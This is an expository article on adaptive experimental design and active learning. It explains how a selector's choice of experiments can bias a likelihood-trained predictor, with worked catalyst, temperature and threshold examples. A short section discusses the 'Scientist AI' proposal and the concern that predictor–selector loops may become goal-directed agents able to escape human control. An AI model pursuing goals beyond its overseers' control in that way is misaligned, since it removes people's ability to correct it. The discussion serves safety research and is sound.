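# How an experiment selector's choice of training data shapes a predictor trained only on likelihood

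## The predictor, the selector and the retraining loop

An experiment-selection loop has two parts, a predictor and a selector. The predictor is a statistical model that gives the probability of each possible outcome of any experiment someone might run. The selector, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a program, chooses which experiments to run. After each round, the operators retrain the predictor on the old and new results together, the selector ranks the possible experiments by the new forecasts, and the cycle repeats. Laboratories use such loops to design enzymes, search for drugs and run psychological tests. Statisticians call this method adaptive experimental design, and machine-learning researchers call it active learning or Bayesian optimisation.

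The predictor is trained only to assign high probability to the recorded results. The selector ranks experiments by a selection objective, the quantity it is designed to increase, such as yield, profit or information gained. This objective is not part of the predictor's training rule, but it determines which results are available for training, so it might still influence the predictor through its data.

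### One round, step by step

Directed evolution improves an enzyme by changing some of its amino acids, testing the variants and building on the best. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) added a predictor and a selector to that process. They wanted an enzyme that makes the *cis* form of a ring-shaped molecule and little of the *trans* form, so their objective was the *cis* yield minus the *trans* yield. They varied five positions in the enzyme, each with twenty possible amino acids, which gives 3.2 million variants.

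The team began with a random sample that gave 216 distinct variants with measured yields. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on these variants to predict the objective from the amino-acid sequence. A selection rule then ranked the variants by those predictions, with some allowance for the networks' uncertainty. The team made and tested the top 90, retrained on the results, and tested 90 more. Nearly a third of the first 90 beat the best variant in the random sample. Over the campaign, the yield of the wanted product rose from 12% to 93%, although the team tested only about 0.01% of the possible variants.

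In a smaller example, a chemist has two catalysts, A and B, and in each trial the reaction either works or fails. The predictor has only two adjustable numbers, or weights, which are the probabilities that the reaction works with A and with B. In the first round, the chemist runs ten trials with each catalyst. The reaction works three times with A and six times with B.

The likelihood of a record is the probability that the predictor assigns to the recorded results. If A's weight is p, the likelihood of A's three successes and seven failures, in the order in which they occurred, is p³(1 − p)⁷. Likelihood training picks the weight that maximizes this number, p = 0.3. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the general rule of choosing the parameters that make the training set most probable. Since products of many probabilities become tiny, practitioners add the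 logarithms of the probabilities instead and reverse the sign. The result is called the log loss, and lower is better. A's record has a log loss of 6.93 if the forecast is 0.5, 6.11 if it is 0.3, and 16.4 if it is 0.9. Likelihood training also applies to outcomes other than success or failure, and *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives the commonly used loss functions from it. Squared error, for example, is the log loss for measurements with normally distributed noise of a fixed size.

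With two weights the chemist can find the best values on paper. A neural network may have millions or billions, and there training goes downhill in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. At p = 0.5 the slope of A's loss is −3/0.5 + 7/0.5 = 8, so training lowers p; at p = 0.3 the slope is zero and p stays put. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes one recorded example at random and moves all the weights against the slope of the loss on that example. In the notation of log loss, the step that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out becomes

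θ ← θ − α ∇[−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)]

where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an experiment, yᵢ for its recorded outcome and α for the size of the step.

Suppose the selector ranks catalysts by their forecast success. It ranks B (0.6) above A (0.3), so it assigns all ten of the next trials to B, and five of them work. The chemist records both the successes and the failures and refits the predictor on the whole record. B's weight moves to 11/20, or 0.55. A's stays at 0.3 because nobody has tried A again, and the selector assigns the third round to B as well.

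Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a policy, in this field, is a function that gives an action for each state an agent can be in. In the catalyst loop, the state is the record so far and the action is the next trial. The policy depends on both the selector's ranking rule and the predictor's forecasts, so retraining can change it even if the ranking rule stays the same. For example, a long enough run of failures with B would return the trials to A.

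### What "no gradient carries the selection objective" means

Write θₜ for the weights after round t and s(x, θₜ) for the score that the selector gives to experiment x. The score depends on the weights, since it uses the forecasts. With one experiment per round, the loop is:

- choose: xₜ₊₁ is the experiment with the highest s(x, θₜ);
- run: the world returns an outcome yₜ₊₁;
- refit: θₜ₊₁ is the set of weights that minimises −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) over every record so far.

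Nobody in this loop adjusts the weights to raise s, though an engineer could do so by working out how s changes with small changes in the weights. The refit treats the records as fixed numbers, and the sum contains only the probabilities of recorded outcomes, so the sum's gradient has no term in s. The refit also doesn't account for how earlier weights influenced the choice of the xᵢ.

All this holds even when the predictor forecasts the same quantity used to select experiments, as it did for Yang and colleagues. The loss measures only the gap between forecast and result, so correctly forecasting that an enzyme will yield 5% scores as well as correctly forecasting a yield of 95%.

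A small change can break the condition. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier trained on log-likelihood is not goal-directed, whereas one that artificially puts double weight on one class has a preference. In the catalyst example, if the chemist counts each of A's successes twice, the best-fitting forecast for A rises from 3/10 to 6/13, about 0.46, on the same ten trials.

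Some researchers deliberately build the goal into the loss. In decision-focused learning, which Liu (2026) reviews in *Decision-Focused Learning*, the loss measures how much worse the decision based on a forecast is than the best available decision. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) distinguishes this method from ordinary training by the gradient each follows. Ordinary training follows the gradient of the prediction error and passes the forecasts to a solver afterwards, while decision-focused training follows the gradient of the decision loss.

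Liu illustrates this with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with conditions x, which range from 0 to 8. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the switch between routes at x = 4, but the correct point is near x = 1. A line that fits the data less well puts the switch at the correct point. The example also contains a remedy that leaves the loss unchanged, which is to measure only between x = 0 and x = 2, where the choice of route is in doubt. A planner could therefore serve the same goal by changing the predictor's loss or by choosing where to measure, but the retraining loop allows only the second.

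The goal can also shape the predictor directly without gradients. If an operator trained twenty predictors and kept the one whose recommendations brought the highest yield, the operator would be selecting on the goal. The goal acts through the data alone only if the operator also chooses among trained predictors by how well they fit the record.

Some current methods use a selector that shares no gradient with the predictor. *Agentic AI Reasoning and Learned Sampling for Task-Aware Projection Selection* (2026), a study of medical scans that use few X-ray views, describes one in which an AI agent proposes a set of views, trains a predictor on them, measures its error on held-out data and proposes another set. The agent's objective is the predictor's accuracy, so it hardly conflicts with the predictor's objective. The conflict can be much greater when the selector optimizes for yield or profit.

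Model-based reinforcement learning has long had that split. In its usual cycle, as described in *Optimistic World Models* (2026), an agent acts in the environment and stores what happens, fits a world model to the stored data, and improves its policy on trajectories that the model generates. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) wrote this cycle as two separate optimisation problems: the model maximises the likelihood of observed transitions, and the controller maximises a reward that is not used to train the model. They noted that the data tend to gather along paths towards the goal, leaving much of the space unexplored, but for simplicity they left the effect of these shifting data out of their analysis. That effect is most of what needs explaining in a loop where the goal influences the predictor only through the data.

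### Three kinds of selector

The goal's possible effects depend on which quantity the selector maximises. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) sorts adaptive experiments by that quantity. An information-seeking selector maximises expected information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about some unknown. An outcome-seeking selector maximises expected utility, the average value of the results themselves. A mixed selector maximises the sum of the two.

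The three selectors can disagree about which trial to run next. Suppose catalyst B's success rate is known from long use to be 0.55, and a new catalyst C comes from a batch that is equally likely to be good, in which case C works nine times in ten, or spoiled, in which case it works one time in ten. The forecast for C is 0.5, so an outcome-seeking selector picks B. An information-seeking selector picks C, because another trial of B would add nothing to what is known about its success rate, while a trial of C would remove, on average, about 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the batch. A mixed selector picks C if it weights one bit of information more heavily than about a tenth of a success.

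A single maximum-likelihood fit gives one forecast per experiment, so a forecast of 0.5 doesn't show whether the probability is well established as 0.5 or equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. A selector that chooses experiments for the information they provide needs a predictor that also tracks its uncertainty, such as an ensemble of networks or a full probability distribution over the weights. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system for cognitive psychology that estimates such distributions from all the data collected so far, then picks the stimuli with the highest expected information gain.

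A pure outcome-seeking selector always picks the option that looks best, so it generally fails to find better ones, as Gautheron and colleagues explain. Designers therefore add some exploration, for example by occasionally trying a treatment that seems inferior. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed score with one adjustable weight on information. In a simulated search for active drug molecules, its selector found 9.75 new structural families on average, compared with 2.00 for a greedy selector.

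The kinds of selector are less distinct than their names suggest, because the designer chooses what the information is about. Among the classical rules that Li and colleagues list, some reduce uncertainty about all of a model's parameters, and others only about which experiment is best. A selector of the second sort would run few experiments to distinguish a poor catalyst from a very poor one. Although it chooses experiments for the information they provide, a preference for good outcomes is built into the definition of useful information.

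### Two questions to keep apart

Whether the selector's goal changes the predictor and whether the two together behave as an agent that pursues the goal are easily confused questions that can have different answers. In the catalyst loop, each weight is a plain frequency of success, with no tilt in favour of B, yet the pair keeps sending trials to whatever seems to work. Conversely, a manager might choose one batch of experiments for profit, train a predictor on the results and never consult it about what to run next. The goal would then have shaped what the predictor can forecast well, even without a loop.

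The selector's choice of training data can change the predictor. In *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE*, Roberts, Ji and colleagues (2025) used existing measurements to simulate protein-design campaigns, with sixteen variants in each of three rounds. When the opening batch held the variants that a protein language model scored as most natural, it contained 3.8 times as many top performers as a random batch. But the predictor trained on that batch was nearly useless for the next round. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.04 with the true ones, compared with 0.27 after a random opening. This predictor was a random forest (an average over many decision trees), so the result does not transfer directly to likelihood training. The result also shows that the predictor lost accuracy, not that it acquired a preference. The loss was avoidable, since a neural network that the team first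 trained on the language model's scores for all single mutants kept a correlation of about 0.48 after the same kind of opening.

The question about agency concerns the predictor and selector together. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three components: the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. A predictor that only returns probabilities has a narrow range of actions and little goal-directedness, and a ranking rule without forecasts has no intelligence. Joined in a loop, they have some of all three. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and replacing it with a better one. Whether the loop improves its own choices in this way depends on further conditions, including which experiments the selector ever tries.

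These questions became pressing when researchers proposed scientific AI that makes predictions but has no preferences. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals in it, because highly capable systems with goals might escape human control. Their proposal includes a research cycle in which the system suggests informative experiments, humans perform them, and the results are added to the data for the next pass. This cycle is a retraining loop with a selector that chooses experiments for the information they provide. They also warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent.

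The 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory, describes a more restricted system that runs no experiments. It averages over two theories when both fit past data equally well, and has no incentive to find out which is right. Someone else, with their own goal, would then have to choose the experiments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), allows the resulting observations into the training data of a later run.

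## What choosing the inputs changes in a likelihood fit

The experiment selector decides how often each experiment appears in the training data. Under certain conditions, this makes no difference to the predictor, and two selectors with opposite goals would lead to the same forecasts. If any of those conditions fails, the selector's goal can influence the predictor, and a single refit is enough to show how.

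In input selection, the selector chooses an experiment before anyone knows its outcome, and the operators record every outcome. In outcome selection, someone keeps or drops a record based on the experiment's outcome.

### When the goal makes no difference

Imagine a predictor that works like a table, with a separate adjustable forecast for every possible experiment. Let w(x) be the share of trials that the selector gives to experiment x. With plenty of data, the average loss is

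Σ w(x) · L(x, f(x))

where f(x) is the forecast for x and L(x, f(x)) is the expected loss of that forecast on the outcomes of x. Training can set each forecast without disturbing the others, so it minimises each term separately, and multiplying a term by a positive number does not move its lowest point. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this argument as one step in a proof about repeated retraining. If catalyst A truly works in 30% of trials and B in 55%, the best forecasts are 0.3 and 0.55, whether A gets one trial in a hundred or ninety-nine.

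The argument requires the selector's coverage, the set of experiments it runs with more than zero probability, to include every input. If w(x) is zero, the term for x vanishes and the data no longer constrain f(x). Hardt therefore assumes that selection never removes an input altogether, and also that the class of possible predictors is unrestricted.

A model class is well-specified if it contains the true relation between experiment and outcome, and misspecified if it does not. The argument holds for any well-specified class, not just a table, as Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. The true parameters therefore have the lowest expected loss at every experiment, and so also in any weighted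 average over experiments. Tian credits Shimodaira (2000) with the first analysis of this effect.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, turn the result into a definition, calling a fitted quantity well-specified if it doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, as long as the inputs vary enough to determine it. They expect this condition to fail in real data more often than not.

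### Why the selection factors cancel

The table argument assumes unlimited data, but a second argument applies to any record, however short. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how outcomes depend on experiments. The probability of the whole record is a product with two factors per trial:

p(record | θ) = Π p(xᵢ | earlier records, θ) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier records, θ)

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, state two conditions that simplify this product: each outcome depends only on the current experiment and θ, and each choice of experiment depends only on the earlier records. The choice factor is then p(xᵢ | earlier records), which does not contain θ. It multiplies the likelihood of every candidate θ by the same number, so it changes neither the maximum-likelihood fit nor the Bayesian posterior (the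 updated probabilities for θ given the record).

The catalyst loop meets both conditions. Its selector ranks catalysts by the predictor's forecasts, but the predictor computes those forecasts from earlier records. The selection objective, however greedy, enters the likelihood only through the factors that cancel. A chemist who planned ten trials of A and twenty of B in advance, and got the same results, would fit the same 0.3 and 0.55.

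Kristensen and Parner illustrate the cancellation with two investigators who measure the effect of a treatment. Investigator A always takes ten measurements. Investigator B stops after five if their average exceeds 1. In the simulated data the true effect is 2, but the first five measurements average only 0.77, so B continues and takes the same ten measurements as A. Given the same prior, both estimate the effect as 0.89, because B's stopping rule doesn't change what B should infer from these ten measurements.

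Public-health surveys rely on the same reasoning. In *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys*, Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues (2015) planned malaria surveys in Malawi in which earlier results determine where the team samples next. They show that the factors for the choice of locations separate from the rest of the likelihood, so analysts can validly fit the measurements as if the locations had been fixed in advance.

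The cancellation applies to how a given record is interpreted. Different selectors still produce different records, and the predictor learns much less from some than from others.

### A class that leaves out the truth

Suppose a reaction's yield depends on temperature, which is set on a scale from 0 to 4. The true yields at temperatures 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, which lie on the curve y = 4x − x². A predictor that can only fit straight lines is misspecified here, and the line it fits depends on which temperatures the selector chooses.

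One selector tests only temperatures 0 and 1 to save on heating. Another tests only 3 and 4 to get fast reactions. A third tests 0 and 4 to learn about the line's slope, since measurements far apart determine a slope most precisely. A fourth tests all five settings.

| Temperatures tested | Best fit | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 2 | Forecast at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | y = 3x | 0 | 6 | 12 |
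| 3 and 4 | y = 12 − 3x | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | y = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| any three, with a quadratic | y = 4x − x² | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Measurements at three different temperatures determine a quadratic, so a predictor that can fit quadratics recovers the true curve from any three. The selector's goal therefore changes the result when the predictor fits a line, but not when it fits a quadratic.

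Training loss does not reveal the problem. Each two-point line fits its own record perfectly, while the flat line y = 2 misses every point it was trained on. Yet over all five temperatures, the squared errors total 184 for y = 3x and 14 for the flat line.

A selector can also do harm when it chooses inputs only for the information they provide. The selector that tested 0 and 4 chose the best places to measure a straight line, but its predictor now forecasts no yield at any temperature. Repeating those two measurements would only confirm the forecast. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* discusses three criteria for choosing informative measurements and warns that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

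The general rule follows from splitting the average log loss in two:

average log loss = constant + Σ w(x) · D(x, θ)

Here D(x, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true outcome probabilities at x and the model's. The constant is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have, so training can reduce only the divergence term. A likelihood fit therefore minimises the average divergence from the true probabilities, weighted by how often the selector chose each input. Lecture notes from Stanford derive this split for a single distribution and cite Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (*Econometrica*, Volume 50, Issue 1, 1982) for the exact conditions.

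If the measurement noise is normal and of fixed size, D is proportional to the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average. Suppose two selectors both test temperatures 0, 1, 3 and 4. One runs nine trials at each of the two cold settings and one at each of the two hot settings, and the other does the reverse. Ignoring noise, the line fitted to the first selector's data rises by about 0.57 per degree, and the line fitted to the second's falls by the same amount. A table would give the same four forecasts from either set of data. The lines differ only because the proportions of trials differ, which is why weights that undo the selection can sometimes correct the fit.

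Buja, Berk and colleagues prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014) that the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) summarizes this as "it matters where the regressors fall." Two studies that fit the same model to the same variables can therefore get different slopes without either making a mistake. The nonlinearity is hard to notice when the inputs cover only a narrow range, because a short piece of a curve looks nearly straight.

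### Few trials, or none

With limited data, even a well-specified predictor is most accurate where the selector sent the most trials. If the chemist gives 90 trials to B and 10 to A, the typical error in the fitted success rate is about 0.05 for B and 0.14 for A. If the numbers were reversed, the forecast for A would be more precise.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give a general bound for predictors trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the excess loss is at most

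Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of records, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information in training and in use. Fisher information measures how sharply a typical trial pins down the parameters. For the table of two catalysts, the trace is t_A/w_A + t_B/w_B, where each t is a catalyst's share of future use and each w its share of trials. If future use is split evenly, an even split of trials gives 2, while a 90-to-10 split gives 5.6. As A's share of trials approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

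Ge and colleagues also prove that no other way of fitting the same data can beat the likelihood fit by more than a constant factor. Recovering most of the accuracy lost through the selector's choices therefore requires different trials, not a better training method. Their theorem assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it applies directly to a selector that sets its proportions in advance, but not to one that adapts.

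Noise also makes the quadratics in the temperature example disagree. A quadratic through temperatures 0, 1 and 2 forecasts the yield at 4 as three times the first measurement, minus eight times the second, plus six times the third. Without noise, this gives the correct answer, 0. With noise, the typical error is about ten times that of a single measurement. If the selector measures at 0, 2 and 4 instead, the forecast at 4 is the measurement there, so it has only the error of a single measurement.

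A well-chosen selection rule can improve accuracy overall. Chipeta and colleagues simulated maps with 100 sampled locations each. When they started with 30 locations and added the rest one at a time, wherever the forecast was least certain, the average prediction variance was 0.24, compared with 0.33 for a plan fixed in advance.

Adaptive choice can bias a forecast even when the selection factors cancel exactly. Suppose a chemist gives each new catalyst one trial, and a second only if the first one works. For a catalyst that truly works half the time, the fitted rate is 0 in half of all cases, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The average is 0.375, which is too low because a second trial happens only after a success, when it can lower the fitted rate but not raise it. Kristensen and Parner's investigator B stops after good results, so B's fitted effect is too high, by about 0.1 on average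 according to their formula. The selection factors still cancel in these cases, because the cancellation concerns the best fit to one record, not the average over all the records the selector might have produced.

For an experiment outside coverage, the predictor has only its starting assumptions. If the predictor is a table, training never changes the initial forecast the programmer set for an untried experiment. A Bayesian predictor uses only its prior. In Kristensen and Parner's example, where the noise and the prior have the same spread, the prior has 9% of the weight after ten measurements. It would have 50% after one and 100% after none.

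Most predictors share weights between inputs, so they extend what they learned to untried experiments, in a way that depends on the architecture and the training method. Suppose the temperature predictor can represent any cubic, including the true curve. Infinitely many cubics fit three measurements perfectly, and gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. After measurements at 0, 1 and 2, this cubic predicts a yield of −18.9 at temperature 4. After measurements at 2, 3 and 4, it predicts 2.0 at temperature 0. Both true yields are 0. The two selectors therefore produce different predictors, even though the class is well-specified and the data have no noise. If each selector measured a fourth temperature, the data would determine the cubic and the predictors would be the same.

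### Choices that depend on something unrecorded

The cancellation fails if the selector's choices depend on relevant information that the record leaves out. Catalyst C, from the earlier example, is equally likely to come from a good batch (success rate 0.9) or a spoiled one (0.1). Suppose spoiled batches look cloudy, and the chemist tests only clear ones but records each input simply as "catalyst C". This is still input selection, because the chemist chooses before seeing any outcome and records every outcome. But the predictor learns a success rate of 0.9 for C, while the average over random batches is 0.5. More trials of the same kind would only narrow its estimate around 0.9.

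Chipeta and colleagues contrast their adaptive surveys with what spatial statistics calls preferential sampling, where the choice of location depends on the quantity being measured beyond what the recorded data show. A survey team can safely go where earlier recorded results were high, but its sampling becomes preferential if it goes where it privately expects high prevalence.

Better records can restore the cancellation. *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman (2015)* points out that a design is not preferential if the choice of location depends on the unknown quantity only through variables the analyst has observed. If the chemist notes whether each batch is clear or cloudy, the predictor has a gap in coverage instead of a wrong forecast, because it learns 0.9 for clear batches and has no data on cloudy ones.

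When the person choosing the data knows something about the true effect, the choice is also evidence about that effect. Kristensen and Parner show how much this can matter by changing one assumption about their two investigators. They now suppose that people set higher stopping thresholds when the true effect is larger, usually about half a unit below it. Investigator B continued after an average of 0.77, so B's threshold was at least 0.77, which suggests an effect of roughly 1.27 or more. Without using the threshold's exact value, B should now estimate the effect as 1.62 instead of 0.89, from the same ten measurements. Investigator A would have continued regardless of the average, so A's estimate stays at 0.89.

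Likelihood training on outcomes alone does not use any evidence contained in the choice of inputs. The predictor in the safety case by Bengio and colleagues should in principle use this evidence, because their formal model includes variables that represent which observations someone collected.

### Records dropped because of their outcomes

Selecting data by outcome changes the probabilities the predictor learns. Suppose an experiment works half the time, and a technician records every success but only one failure in five. Out of 100 trials, the technician records 50 successes and 10 failures, so likelihood training fits a success rate of 50/60, or 0.83. In general, selective recording multiplies the odds of success by the recording rate for successes divided by the recording rate for failures. Here that ratio is five, so even odds become five to one.

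Neither a more flexible model nor more data would help, because 0.83 is the correct success rate among the recorded trials. Dropping failures at random has the same effect, on average, as giving successes extra weight in the loss. Discarding half of catalyst A's failures, for example, would do much the same as counting its successes twice. A selector that filters outcomes can therefore bias the predictor towards good results, even though the predictor is still trained only on likelihood. Choosing inputs cannot do this to a table trained on enough data with complete records.

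Kristensen and Parner describe a subtler case. An investigator runs all the planned trials, finds the point at which the running success rate was highest, discards everything after it and reports the study as if it had stopped there. Every remaining record is genuine, and the result looks like an ordinary trial that ended early. But the selection factors do not cancel, because this cut-off depends on later results that are no longer in the record, whereas a legitimate stopping rule uses only the results so far.

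### What this means for large neural networks

Ge and colleagues argue that modern applications are "approximately" well-specified because large neural networks can represent a wide range of relations. If so, a network should be closer to the quadratic than to the straight line, and the choice of inputs should matter less. However, they offer this as a reason to study the well-specified case, not as a measured result. Their bound also holds only when the number of records exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of parameters, and large networks often have more parameters than records. Such a network is like the cubic with three measurements, where the class contains the truth but the data do not identify it.

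Flexibility also doesn't guarantee that plain likelihood training is the best method. Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Ma and others that, for a broad class of smooth functions with no fixed number of parameters, the ordinary fit is worse than the best available method when the inputs shift.

The usual ways of training a network, such as penalising large weights, bring back some dependence on the selector. Suppose a table predictor is trained on squared error plus a penalty of λ · f(x)² for each forecast. The best forecast for an experiment x that gets a share w(x) of the trials is then w(x) / (w(x) + λ) times the true average. With λ = 0.1, the forecast is 90% of the true average for an experiment that gets 90% of the trials, but only half for one that gets 10%. Hardt's proof also allows a penalty, but it is counted once per trial, so it shrinks every forecast by the same factor. With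 the per-forecast penalty, the unequal shrinkage fades if λ gets smaller as the data grow.

Limited computing power has a similar effect. If the predictor is a table with a separate forecast for each experiment, stochastic gradient descent adjusts a forecast only when it processes a record of that experiment, so if training ends early, the forecasts for rarely chosen experiments are still near their starting values. In a network, records of other experiments also change the forecast, which may make it more or less accurate.

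A direct way to test this would be to train the same network separately on the records of two selectors with different goals, then compare the forecasts on a common random set of experiments. If the difference shrank as both records grew, the cause would be a shortage of data. If it remained despite full coverage and long training, misspecification would be more likely. The protein-design simulations by Roberts and colleagues came close to such a test. A selective opening batch harmed their pretrained neural network much less than their random forest, which suggests that good starting assumptions can make up for some missing coverage. But the batches were too small to show whether the effect of selection would disappear with more data.

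The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues handles several of these problems by assumption. It requires that the class of models contain at least one correct one, on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. It also requires that, in the limit, the data reveal everything observation could reveal about the world's causal structure. The analysis does not cover corrections for finite data and computing power, or adversarially chosen data. The first requirement is about the predictor, but the second depends on whoever picks the experiments, and a selector that optimizes only for yield and has stopped testing catalyst A has no incentive to meet it.

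## Sampling bias in active learning and its correction

In active learning, a learner chooses which examples it will be trained on. Each example needs a label, such as whether a molecule binds to a target, and labels take time and money to obtain. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random choice would need. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an extreme example, in which the learner must find the point on a line where the labels switch from minus to plus. If a learner that picks points at random needs a million labels, one that repeatedly asks for the label at the middle of the remaining interval needs about 20.

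Most active learners do not optimize for yield or profit. Their selection rules still skew the training data, and weighting the examples can correct only part of the resulting bias.

### How active learners choose

Uncertainty sampling picks the experiment whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. When the outcome is success or failure, this is the experiment with a predicted probability of success closest to 0.5. The rule is simple and popular, but it doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to chance. A catalyst that has worked in half of 10,000 trials would still get the top score, although another trial would add almost no information.

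Expected information gain removes the part of the uncertainty that is due to chance. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, write it as

gain(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)]

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome y, and the second is what would remain if the parameters θ were known. For the catalyst that is known to work half the time, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For catalyst C, the second term is 0.47, which gives the 0.53 bits mentioned earlier.

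This rule gives equal weight to information about every parameter, whether or not it is needed. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore propose a rule in which the designer specifies which experiments the predictor will have to forecast, and the selector picks the trial expected to reduce uncertainty about those forecasts the most.

The two kinds of gain can move in opposite directions. Suppose the forecasts matter only between 0 and 1, and the predictor assumes a smooth curve whose values at distant points are nearly unrelated. Someone measures the curve at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information gained about the stretch from 0 to 1 shrinks to zero.

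The problem also appears in practice. In a simulated task with 100,000 unlabelled points, the rule based on information about parameters did much worse than random choice because it kept picking points at the extremes, while the rule with a stated target did well. The rule with a stated target also had a large advantage on images of handwritten digits when the pool contained all ten digits but only 1s and 7s mattered.

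### A learner that settles on the wrong boundary

Dasgupta's best-known example has four groups of points on a line. The learner must split the line with one threshold, labeling points to its left minus and points to its right plus.

| Group, left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | minus |
| 2 | 5% | plus |
| 3 | 5% | minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
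| 4 | 45% | plus |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels, which probably all come from the two large outer groups (a 59% chance with five labels). It then places its threshold near the middle of the line, inside group 3, and queries the label of the nearest unlabelled point. That point and every later one are also in group 3. The learner converges on the switch inside group 3 and misclassifies all of group 2, an error of 5%. Even infinitely many labels would not help, because the learner never samples group 2.

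A few labels from group 2 might not be enough either. Suppose the learner has 100 labels from group 3, half of them minus, and then gets 10 from group 2. The wrong threshold makes 10 errors on these labels and the best one makes 50, so an unweighted fit keeps the wrong threshold. But the two groups are equally common in the population. If each label from group 2 counts ten times to reflect this, the wrong threshold has a weighted error of 100 and the best one has 50, so the learner switches to the best one.

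Dasgupta describes another remedy, in which the learner keeps every threshold consistent with the labels so far and queries a label wherever those thresholds give different predictions. When only the outer groups have been labeled, the remaining thresholds give different predictions for group 2, so the learner samples it. The learner also fills in the labels it does not query, which keeps the mix of training inputs the same as in the population.

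### Importance weighting, step by step

Importance weighting makes rarely chosen experiments count for more. Suppose a chemist cares equally about forecasts for catalysts A and B, but the selector prefers B. The correction has three steps:

1. Before each trial, the selector gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9, draws one at random, and records the probability of the one it drew.
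2. The chemist runs the trial and records the outcome.
3. In the refit, the program divides the loss on each record by the recorded probability, and by 2 because there are two catalysts. A record of A then has a weight of 5, and a record of B a weight of 0.56.

If the predictor's average loss is 1.0 on A and 0.7 on B, its average over the two catalysts is 0.85. The plain average over the selector's trials would be 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, which is too low. The weighted average is 0.1 × 5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.7 = 0.85. Each weight divides by the probability of choosing that catalyst, so the probabilities cancel and the estimate is unbiased as long as they are all above zero, even if the selector changes them every round.

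The same weights partly correct the temperature example. Weighting by the inverse proportions gives the same flat line, y = 1.5, for the two selectors whose lines sloped in opposite directions. The best line for all five temperatures is y = 2, but weighting cannot recover it because neither selector tested temperature 2, where the yield is highest.

In the catalyst case, if A's probability were zero, the estimate would be 0.35, which is B's correct half of the average without A's half. If A's probability is 0.001, the estimate is still correct on average, but a single campaign of 100 trials is nearly useless. About nine campaigns in ten would contain no trial of A and give 0.35. A campaign with one trial of A would give about 5.35, because that record has a weight of 500.

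Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that a learner with importance weights converges to the best predictor in its class, even if the class does not contain the truth. For a general selection rule, the proof requires every selection probability to stay above a fixed minimum p. The learner may then need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 200 times as many when p is 0.1. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still assumes a minimum above zero in its analysis of this method.

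The method did much better in experiments than in the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues set the probability of requesting each label by how much the still-plausible predictors disagreed about the example. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, their learner matched one trained on all 2,000 labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. On five standard data sets, a simpler version with a minimum probability of 0.1 used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was lower than ordinary learning's on two sets and slightly higher on the other three.

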